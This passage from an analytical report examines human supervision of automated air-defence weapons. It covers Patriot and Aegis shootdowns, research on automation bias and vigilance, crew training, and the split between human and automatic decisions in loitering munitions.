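*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, places the responsibility much earlier, describing brittle and opaque systems as "upstream design problems, not operator problems". It argues that the conditions for overseeing a weapon are largely set once it is fielded. The group wants the weapon itself certified before the government awards a contract, so that officials know where it is likely to fail.

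*Machine Failing* supports that view with a Patriot failure from 1991. The computer's tracking lost precision after the system ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a software patch, but gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the system for so long. On February 25 an Iraqi missile got past a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The article argues that a better organizational culture in the Army could not have prevented the failure, because the cause was a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors.

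The GAO reported in 1992 that the Army had warned Patriot units about "very long" run times a few days before the failure, but had not specified how long that was. The battery that failed had been running for about 100 hours. Operators could not have discovered the fault themselves, but a clear instruction to restart the computer every few hours would probably have protected the battery until the patch arrived.

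Training can teach a crew to spot a mislabelled aircraft by comparing the track's label with its speed and height, but this works only if the display shows that information and the crew has time to look. The system's design therefore limits what training can achieve, though it still matters whether instructors tell crews about faults the designers already know about.

### Ukraine's Patriot crews

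In January 2023 about 65 Ukrainian soldiers began Patriot training at Fort Sill, Oklahoma. They finished in about ten weeks. The American course for operators alone takes twice as long. At 48 hours a week, the Ukrainians' training came to about 480 hours, less than a tenth of Norman's minimum. On May 4, within weeks of receiving the system, Ukraine used it to shoot down a Russian Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile. The Pentagon confirmed the interception.

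The trainees already had experience of Soviet-designed air defences, many of them in combat, and the American officers training them said this helped them learn fast. Norman's rule counts earlier relevant practice, so an operator with three years on another missile system may already have had more than 5,000 hours of it. But counting earlier practice makes the rule hard to refute, because prior experience can explain almost any quick success. The Ukrainian case does show that experienced operators can learn a new system much faster than the normal course suggests.

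Intercepting missiles also doesn't test whether a crew can recognize when the computer has mislabelled a target. Crews defending Kyiv faced frequent, real attacks, so a missile warning was far more likely to be true for them than for the American crews in 2003. Trusting the computer was therefore a better policy in Kyiv, regardless of how the crews were trained.

Later results were mixed, for reasons that had little to do with the original ten weeks of training. US inspectors general reported in August 2025 that Ukraine was struggling to use Patriot consistently against Russian ballistic missiles because Russia had improved its tactics and made some missiles manoeuvre. Certified crews may need new training when enemy missiles change, and training cannot make up for a shortage of interceptors.

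The crash of a Ukrainian F-16 on August 26, 2024, may have involved a failure of identification. The jet went down during a large Russian missile and drone attack, killing its pilot, Oleksii Mes. Ukrainian MP Mariana Bezuhla said that a Ukrainian Patriot had shot it down because units had failed to coordinate. Early press reports, citing officials, also mentioned pilot error and mechanical failure as possible causes. The military confirmed the loss and opened an investigation. President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed the air force commander on August 30 but did not attribute the decision to friendly fire.

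The date, the death and the investigation are established, but those early accounts do not show whether a Patriot fired at the aircraft, how the Patriot's computer labelled the track or who approved any launch. Even confirmed friendly fire would not show that short training was to blame, because a broken transponder or a missing warning about the F-16's route could also mislead an experienced crew. The case should therefore not count for or against the ten-week course.

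### Tired crews and new drone defences

American Patriot units have had little time for the longer training Hawley wanted. In July 2025 General James Mingus, then the Army's vice chief of staff, called them a very stressed part of the force and said that one battalion in the Middle East had been deployed for nearly 500 days. A unit following the usual six-month schedule would need to repeat Table VIII at least twice in that time. A battery on alert can't easily take its radar and launchers away from the base they protect so that crews can practise, and the soldiers best able to teach are also the ones it most needs on shift.

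The crews are also young. On June 23, 2025, two Patriot batteries helped defend Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian ballistic missiles. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that about 44 American soldiers had stayed to defend the base. The oldest was a 28-year-old captain, and the youngest was a 21-year-old who had served for less than two years. Caine rightly praised their performance. Qatar had closed its airspace before the attack, which removed most of the aircraft the crews might have hit by mistake and probably did more to prevent a wrongful shootdown than another year of training would have.

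Staffing is also a problem at sea. The GAO reported in September 2024 that the Navy's carriers, surface ships and attack submarines were short of nearly 14,000 enlisted sailors in late 2023. The audit dealt with maintenance and did not measure air defence skills, but sailors who are covering for missing colleagues have fewer hours for team exercises, and a faulty console gives them worse information.

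Counter-drone weapons extend the training problem to people who have never worked in air defence. The US military opened a joint counter-drone school at Fort Sill in 2023, with courses that last days or weeks. That may be long enough to learn to operate a jammer or a simple gun, but it is much too short to learn how weather affects the software's ability to tell a drone from a helicopter, especially for a guard who will use the weapon only occasionally.

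In January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general warned that conflicting policies had left some US installations without clear authority to defend themselves against drones. A base can't realistically test when its operators should fire if it's unclear whether they may fire at all. Its commander needs to settle who may use the weapon, in which mode and against what before instructors can teach those decisions or evaluators can certify operators to make them.

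## Experiments on people supervising automated systems

Hawley's doubts about whether anyone can supervise Patriot reliably came from watching and interviewing crews. Experimenters can test the same doubts under controlled conditions.

Researchers have studied three effects in people who supervise automated systems. Vigilance decline means people watching for rare events miss more of them as time passes. Automation bias can lead people to miss an event because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission) or to act on a wrong warning or recommendation (an error of commission). Loss of situation awareness means a supervisor no longer has an up-to-date picture of events, and so performs badly when the automation fails and they must take over.

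### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators on anti-submarine patrols could watch their screens effectively. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had airmen watch a blank dial alone for two hours. A pointer moved around it one step a second and occasionally jumped two steps, about 12 times in each half hour. The airmen had to press a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour, 26 percent in the second and 28 percent in the last.

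Mackworth also prevented most of the decline, either by alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest or by telling people after each signal whether they had caught or missed it. Commanders can schedule the rest breaks, but they can't give this feedback on a real watch, because nobody knows at the time what the operator has missed.

### Errors with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid with people who had none. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with the aid. The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, but sometimes failed to report an event or gave a wrong recommendation.

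Students with the aid responded to only about 60 percent of the events it failed to report, while students without it responded to about 97 percent of the same events. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it roughly two-thirds of the time, although their instruments showed the correct readings. The unaided students' results show that the task was easy. The students with the aid missed events because they had stopped checking the instruments themselves.

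### Civilians and cadets with AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Michael Horowitz formerly led the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds, a teammate described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst then made a recommendation, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

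People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI.

However, changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. On average, participants identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than tossing a coin, so many had good reason to accept help. With only two possible answers, and if the person and the machine make errors independently, the chance that the machine is right when they disagree is

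m(1 − h) ÷ [m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)]

where *m* is the machine's accuracy and *h* is the person's. If the machine is right 90 percent of the time and the person 53 percent, the machine is right in 89 percent of disagreements. For a person who is right 77 percent of the time, it is right in 73 percent. But if the machine's accuracy drops to 50 percent, it is right in only 23 percent of that person's disagreements with it. An operator therefore needs to know how accurate the machine is under current conditions, which the Patriot crews of 2003 did not.

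*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment, run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The civilian comparison group was 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all trials analysed, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

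Training may explain the difference, but the cadets may also have been better at the task. They identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The difference remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, but the model could not adjust for the date of the test. The civilians took it in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues consider this well-calibrated trust, but that requires an informative description, and in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. Patriot crews in 2003 also trusted a system because the Army had told them it was reliable.

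Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45 percent figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. It covers 516 cadet trials, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 percent ≈ 519). If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

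Time pressure may make automation bias more severe without making it more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI assistance in pathology, participants under time pressure showed the bias no more often, but they gave more weight to the AI's wrong output and their performance dropped further. It is unclear how this result would apply to air defence, because the decision to launch is yes or no, while a medical estimate can be wrong by varying amounts.

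### Taking over when the automation fails

A 2014 meta-analysis in the journal *Human Factors* pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system is more automated if it does more of a given step or takes over later steps, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and by results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

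| Result | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and the operator took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 (not statistically significant) |

More automation tended to improve results while the system worked and worsen them when it failed. The numbers measure how consistent these tendencies were, not how large, so −0.34 does not mean a 34 percent drop in performance.

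The trade-off was steeper in six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that selects an action. Tau was +0.68 for performance in normal operation and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it seems to rest on only the two experiments that measured performance after a failure. If the finding holds, it matters for semi-automatic as well as automatic weapons. A Patriot computer analyses information when it labels a track and selects an action when it recommends a launch.

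Leaving the last step to a person may still help. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared two kinds of automation in a simulated weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left the release to them than when it did everything. The paper concluded that pilots should keep control of the release. However, the faster responses do not show that the pilots would have noticed a misidentified target.

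Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using such experiments to predict how people will perform in reasonably complex systems. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably, so researchers should derive design principles from observations of the real setting. Hawley's work on Patriot is closer to that approach.

### TADMUS: tests with naval teams

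After the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers tested displays and training on teams in a simulated combat information centre, the room from which officers direct a ship's weapons.

Early tests showed that experienced officers made simple memory errors under pressure, such as confusing track 7003 with track 7033 or misremembering whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first assessment of a threat despite new information. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, describe a prototype display meant to reduce these errors. The display plotted each track's past height and distance, and listed the evidence for and against the current assessment. The designers deliberately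 left the decisions to the officers.

Eight expert teams, each centred on a captain and a tactical action officer, went through four crowded peacekeeping scenarios, two with the prototype and two without. With the prototype:

- they identified more of the critical tracks early and midway through a scenario, but not late in it;
- they were more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats;
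- they needed to exchange less sensor data by voice.

All three improvements were statistically significant (p < 0.05). Morrison and colleagues show the sizes of the improvements mainly in charts rather than in the text. The number of tracks that teams warned, or illuminated with radar, did not change.

The officers rated the prototype's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and thought the list of evidence would help prevent fire at friendly or neutral aircraft. Their opinion is informed, but Morrison and colleagues do not report how many wrongful engagements occurred with and without the display. If the display sped up defensive action without improving identification, it could increase wrongful engagements.

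TADMUS researchers also tested team training. *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) analysed an experiment with six five-person teams made up almost entirely of military officers. Green, a naval officer, was one of the participants. Two teams received no special training. The other four learned to recognize signs of stress, anticipate what colleagues needed and help anyone who was overloaded. In two of those four, the tactical action officer also summarized the situation for the team every three minutes.

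Observers rated each team on seven-point scales before and after the training. The trained teams' average scores rose, while those of the untrained teams hardly changed. The effect of training was statistically significant (p = 0.011), and stress in the scenario had no significant effect. The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the 24 ratings analyzed came from two observers scoring the same 12 simulated battles, and only six teams took part.

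By 1999 the programme was preparing to test the display and the training together. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a plan to compare eight teams that had both with eight that had neither. The researchers estimated that all the training methods TADMUS had developed would take about 12½ hours, and shortened them to fit the experiment. The paper contains no results.

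### From the laboratory to the battery

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Experience doesn't seem to remove the effects, though. Professional pilots also made automation errors in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers. Three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used experts, and the researchers found no sign that the experts differed from the students, but three are too few to rule out a difference.

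Certified crews have practised their task far more than most participants had, which should help them notice when something looks wrong. The higher stakes could make them more careful, or frighten them into firing. Experimenters cannot ethically make people believe that a missile is about to kill them, so the effect of such high stakes is likely to remain untested.

Real events are rare, which probably makes supervision harder in a battery than in a laboratory. Mackworth's airmen saw about 24 signals an hour. In the 2003 war, about 60 Patriot batteries carried out 11 engagements in 30 days. If all the batteries operated around the clock, each averaged one engagement per 3,900 hours, or more than five months. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image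 in a hundred did.

A Patriot crew has some protection against this effect because the system alerts them to an incoming missile, but it does not alert them when it mislabels a friendly aircraft.

Operators may also find a machine's rare errors harder to catch when the machine is reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. In the aircraft identification experiments, about half the advice was wrong. Operators would probably trust a weapon that mislabels one track in 10,000 much more, and check it much less. In a direct test of this, each participant would need an average of 10,000 trials to see one error.

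The experiments therefore provide good evidence that these effects exist and that design and training can change them, but they cannot be used to predict the error rate of a particular weapon and crew. The measured percentages may be too high because real crews are better trained, or too low because real systems make errors much less often.

### Which remedies have measured effects

In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some of their 24 participants to rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training. Those participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely.

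Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following a wrong recommendation) but not errors of omission (missing a problem the system did not flag). A likely reason is that people can check a recommendation but have no cue to look for a problem the system misses. In the same study, two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. A second operator watching the same display may therefore add little protection, unless that person has a different source of information or a specific duty to challenge the first.

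The evidence on accountability is mixed. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students who expected to be held accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation errors. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Professionals may already feel accountable, so a further reminder changes little. If that is true of missile crews, the prospect of punishment would do less to prevent wrongful shootdowns than armed forces might hope.

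Interface changes have some of the best support, because the TADMUS display improved the performance of experienced naval officers on a realistic task. The measured gains were in awareness and defensive action, though, and did not include fewer wrongful shots.

Governments have mostly chosen training as their response to automation bias. By October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce the bias. A draft from the UN talks in May 2025 calls on states to "detect, correct or mitigate" it as far as possible. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that training and changes in procedure, the favoured responses to over-reliance, do not address all its causes.

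Hawley wants Patriot crews to have longer and more varied practice, but no published study has tested whether this reduces wrongful engagements. The same is true of some other widely recommended remedies. The Army could test Hawley's proposal during the simulated air battles that Patriot units already fight, by randomly assigning crews to the old or new training and comparing how often they fire at mislabelled friendly aircraft.

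## Two warship shootdowns in which people made the decision

Two US Navy cruisers with the Aegis combat system mistakenly shot down aircraft after their captains decided to fire. The *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, and the *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter in 2024. Many people who worry about automated weapons would keep a trained officer in charge of the final decision to fire, and these cases show how that safeguard can fail.

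### Seven minutes aboard the *Vincennes*

On the morning of July 3, 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Some of the boats had fired at the cruiser's helicopter. Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas at 10:17 Iranian time, 27 minutes late. Civilian and military aircraft shared the airport, and Iran had recently moved at least one F-14 fighter there.

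Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) therefore allows a rare comparison of what the computer recorded with what the crew believed.

| Iranian time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude in Aegis (feet) | What people did |
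|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | An operator labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reported a military transponder code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship told the regional commander it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 10:22 | 20 | About 10,000 | The captain held fire |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of falling altitude began soon afterwards |
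| 10:24:05 | About 12 | About 12,400 | The captain turned the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile left the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hit |

Aegis showed the airliner climbing throughout, with a civilian transponder code. The report of an F-14 probably came from a separate IFF unit, which an operator had to re-aim by hand as a target moved. The operator left it pointed at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered the unit's query.

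A sailor also checked the airline schedule and found no matching flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the airliner's late departure.

The reports of descent are harder to explain. A petty officer called out that the aircraft was descending whenever the internal circuit was free, and was shouting by the end, although the petty officer's own console showed the altitude rising. Three others supported these reports, perhaps because they had heard the petty officer make them. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer might have confused altitude with distance, which was falling. Navy medical experts proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced an attack is coming unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief.

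The crew may also have looked up the wrong aircraft. Aegis first numbered the airliner 4474, then adopted 4131, the number another American ship was using. A British ship's data link later applied 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the *Vincennes* briefly called up the track of that aircraft, which was flying at 448 knots. The ship afterwards reported the supposed F-14 at 445 knots, although the airliner never exceeded about 385. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this does not rule out someone using the old number by mistake.

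Captain Will Rogers was focused mostly on the gunboats, and the large screen he was watching could not display altitude. He relied on an air warfare officer beside him, who passed on the reports without checking them, although the officer's own console would have shown the climb at a glance.

### Permission, rules and warnings

Only Rogers and his tactical action officer could release weapons. Rogers also asked the regional commander for approval, and the commander agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. But the commander had no usable live data link and knew only what the *Vincennes* had reported, so his approval gave the airliner no independent protection.

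The rules of engagement required positive identification before firing, except against a hostile act or hostile intent. Crews had local orders to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Other guidance described the most serious threat as a suicide attack by a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. This made it very difficult for an airliner to appear innocent, since using a civilian transponder code or flying along an air corridor could be a disguise. Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, but the crew got the altitude wrong.

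American warships sent the aircraft nine radio warnings. Five went out on a military distress frequency, which airliners do not normally monitor, and four on the civilian one. Most identified the aircraft by course and speed, so it was unclear to pilots whom the ship was addressing. The last civilian warning, from the frigate *Sides*, included the transponder code but came about a minute before launch. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilots were probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress frequency. Their silence was weak evidence of an attack because an innocent crew would probably have been silent too.

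Firing the missile required many human actions. One operator asked for a guidance radar more than 20 times because an inexperienced colleague had not completed the authorization sequence. That colleague kept pressing "engage" before choosing a weapon. These steps ensured that the missile was ready and that someone had authorized it, but none required anyone to compare the reported altitude with the recorded one.

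### The official verdict and its critics

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he was given and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. Rogers had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds. Fogarty also found that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal in the decision to fire. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted this, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. He saw "no other prudent or responsible course" and thought Iran bore the main responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a gun battle. In his first public account, Crowe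 had repeated the crew's errors by describing the aircraft as diving and outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

The best evidence against Crowe's conclusion is that the crew of the *Sides*, about 18 miles away, recognized the aircraft as harmless from information available at the time. At least one operator judged the track to be a regular civilian flight. The captain, Commander David Carlson, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, decided the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention to another track. His decision was easier, however, because the *Sides* was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for it.

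Carlson wrote in the magazine *Proceedings* in 1989 that the *Vincennes* had seemed consistently aggressive in the weeks before the shootdown. In 1992 *Newsweek* accused the Navy of hiding that the ship had been in Iranian waters, and Crowe denied a cover-up. The declassified findings confirm that the *Vincennes* entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle, although its crew said in one warning that the ship was operating in international waters.

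Critics of the official account blame Rogers for getting into a situation that left so little time. The rules allowed a ship to pursue attackers into Iranian waters while they remained an imminent threat, and the dispute is partly about whether the gunboats still posed that threat. Rogers may have had a good option at 10:13, when the *Vincennes* opened fire on the boats, even if he had none at 10:24.

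Crist reported an administrative censure of one officer, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci ordered it withdrawn, according to a memo in the Department of Defense's official copy. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig as the officer faulted for not verifying what he told the captain. Rogers commanded the ship until 1989 and later received the Legion of Merit for that service. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

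### *Gettysburg*, December 2024

The *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defence for the carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts. In the early hours of December 22, 2024, the group's aircraft were returning from its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* that the group had spent several hours defending itself against missiles and drones.

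The crew of the *Gettysburg* mistook two returning F/A-18s for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired one missile at each. The first jet's crew saw the missile turn toward them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The ship's crew also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*.

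The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, several checks that could have identified the jets were unreliable that night:

- The ship's IFF system had intermittent faults, and the sailors on duty did not know it was failing.
- Link 16, the data link through which aircraft share their positions and identities, had been unreliable for weeks.
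- The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that information about the IFF fault was lost when one group of operators handed over to the next. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The captain, Justin Hodges, had been surprised to learn that commanders had reassigned some strike jets to air defence, and had called superiors to object.

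Several checks give less protection if nobody knows which are working. Suppose four independent checks each fail to identify one friendly aircraft in 20. All four would fail for only one friendly aircraft in 160,000 (20⁴). But if two are broken, that rises to one in 400. A crew that still trusts all four will be far too confident that an unidentified track is hostile.

Despite certification before deployment, the crew also had little recent practice with the carrier group. In the 45 days before the shootdown, the *Gettysburg* had operated with the group for only seven, and the ship had not helped plan that night's strike. One official told investigators that the group's joint training at sea had lasted only two days, which left no time to try a different approach when something went wrong.

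After the first launch, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on a track that the crew had labelled as a missile, but the officer supervising the battle did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The launches were at most about two minutes apart, so an immediate order might have prevented the second shot or diverted the missile.

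### How the Navy judged the captain

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes the finding that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". Investigators thought Hodges could have understood and addressed the faulty equipment and the crew's weaknesses. They also criticized the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology and for a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a superior is making a mistake. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had failed to assess the total risk in the carrier group.

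U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) states only that the service took "appropriate accountability actions". A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had no obligation to publish them. Hodges handed over command in January 2025, but this is not evidence that he was punished. The Washington Times reports that he had completed a standard two-year tour, and although some reports say the Navy relieved him, it also uses "relieved" for routine changes of command.

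The two inquiries used different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers mainly on what the crew had told him, whereas the *Gettysburg* investigators judged Hodges on "the totality of information available". Rogers would probably have failed the *Gettysburg* standard, because consoles around him showed the correct altitude. Hodges might have met Fogarty's standard if he had accepted his crew's identification in good faith.

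The later standard is better for preventing accidents because it makes captains responsible for checking whether their information is sound. It can be unfair if it holds them responsible for information that nobody could have found in time. In this case the faults had been appearing for weeks, so the crew and its commanders had time to deal with them. Neither captain appears to have lacked the authority to fire, and in both cases the mistake was misidentifying the target.

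### The Red Sea record and the *Gravely*

The Red Sea campaign provides some of the missing data on how often warships fire correctly. The Houthis had tried to attack US naval forces more than 200 times by the time of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, according to a chart described by Air Force Times. In January 2025 the head of the Navy's surface forces, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, said that ships had fired 220 air defence missiles and 160 five-inch shells in about 15 months. The missiles included 120 SM-2s, the type the *Gettysburg* used. His figures count ammunition fired, not targets destroyed, and leave out later fighting in 2025.

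Two of the 220 missiles, or 0.9 percent, were fired at friendly jets. If ships usually fired two missiles at each hostile target, there were about 111 engagements, and 1.8 percent of them were against friendly jets. Both percentages are rough estimates because the number of missiles per target is an assumption and other mistakes may be secret. The two shots also came from one ship in one episode, so they are poor evidence of a stable error rate.

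Even so, 1.8 percent is far below the 18 percent for Patriot engagements in 2003. The difference doesn't prove that Navy crews were better, because the Houthis fired many more missiles and drones than Iraq did. A larger share of the alarms would therefore have been real even with equally good crews and equipment.

The Navy has not published how many of these engagements took place in each Aegis mode, so error rates with and without automatic fire cannot be compared. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then the Navy's commander in the Middle East, told CBS in February 2024 that crews had 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot down a ballistic missile, which suggests that people were making at least some of the decisions.

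Crews could also fire too late. On January 30, 2024, a Houthi cruise missile got within about a mile of the destroyer *Gravely* before the ship shot it down with its Phalanx gun. It is not publicly known why longer-range weapons had not stopped it. A captain who knew of that attack would have had good reason to decide quickly about an unidentified track.

### Whether more automation would have helped

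The *Vincennes* case is the best argument for more automation, because the computer's information was right and the people misreported it. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reports that senior officers had feared the disaster would discredit Aegis, until leaks from the inquiry put the blame on the crew. One of the ship's automatic identification rules labelled a track "assumed enemy" only if it was flying at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the airliner's speed. If the system had fired automatically, and only on tracks that fast, it would not have shot down flight 655.

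But the result depends on the rule. If the crew had allowed automatic fire at anything labelled "assumed enemy" within 20 miles, the airliner would have qualified as a target, because an operator had given it a similar label based on where it took off. Rogers held fire at that distance and waited more than a minute for better information. The crew had also put the ship's working Phalanx gun in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, which suggests they did not want it firing unsupervised.

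The *Gettysburg* shootdown is weaker evidence for automation because some of the ship's own information was faulty. A jet preparing to land usually flies more slowly than a cruise missile, so a narrow rule based on speed might have excluded it as a target. But the published accounts do not give the speeds Aegis recorded or explain why the crew took the jets for missiles. If the faults distorted the tracks themselves, an automatic mode would have used the same bad data.

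The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are the clearest counterexamples. The computer displayed missiles that did not exist, and one battery fired automatically once its launchers were ready.

| Case | Computer's information | What people believed | Would automatic fire have spared the aircraft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Correct: a climbing aircraft with a civilian code | A descending F-14 | Yes, under a narrow rule for fast missiles |
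| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Unreliable IFF and data link | Cruise missiles | Unclear |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Wrong: an anti-radiation missile | The same | Probably not |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Wrong: a ballistic missile | The same | No; the battery was already in automatic mode |

Automatic fire prevents the mistakes people make when reading or passing on correct data, but it also gives them no chance to notice that the data are wrong. A commander who chooses a mode in advance cannot know which kind of error will occur in the next engagement.

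Automation can help a crew without deciding whether to fire. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and the Navy's TADMUS programme later tested better displays with experienced officers. A computer could also warn the captain when a spoken report contradicts the track, which could have helped Rogers, or when IFF has stopped working properly, which could have helped Hodges.

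The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the *Gettysburg* shootdown. According to TWZ, officials found that the IFF problem also affected other ships.

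## Human authorization and abort control in loitering munitions

The operator of a loitering munition is often better placed than the crew of the *Gettysburg*, who had little time to identify two jets and little chance of calling back a missile. This type of armed drone can circle for tens of minutes while people study its video, and some designs let them call off the attack even after the dive begins. The operator's control depends on which decisions the designers left to people and on whether the radio link lasts until someone needs it.

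### Six decisions in one attack

An attack with a loitering munition involves six decisions:

- permission to launch, which a commander gives for a mission;
- the search area, meaning where the munition may look and for how long;
- target selection, the choice of one object from everything in view;
- confirmation that the object is what it appears to be and that the rules allow an attack;
- commitment, when the munition leaves its circuit and dives;
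- abort, the decision to call off the attack.

On a small loitering munition, one tap on a screen can select a vehicle, confirm it as the target and start the dive, so the operator has no separate step at which to reconsider. An army can add one by giving the dive its own control, or by requiring a second person, preferably one with different information, to confirm the target.

### Consent and veto

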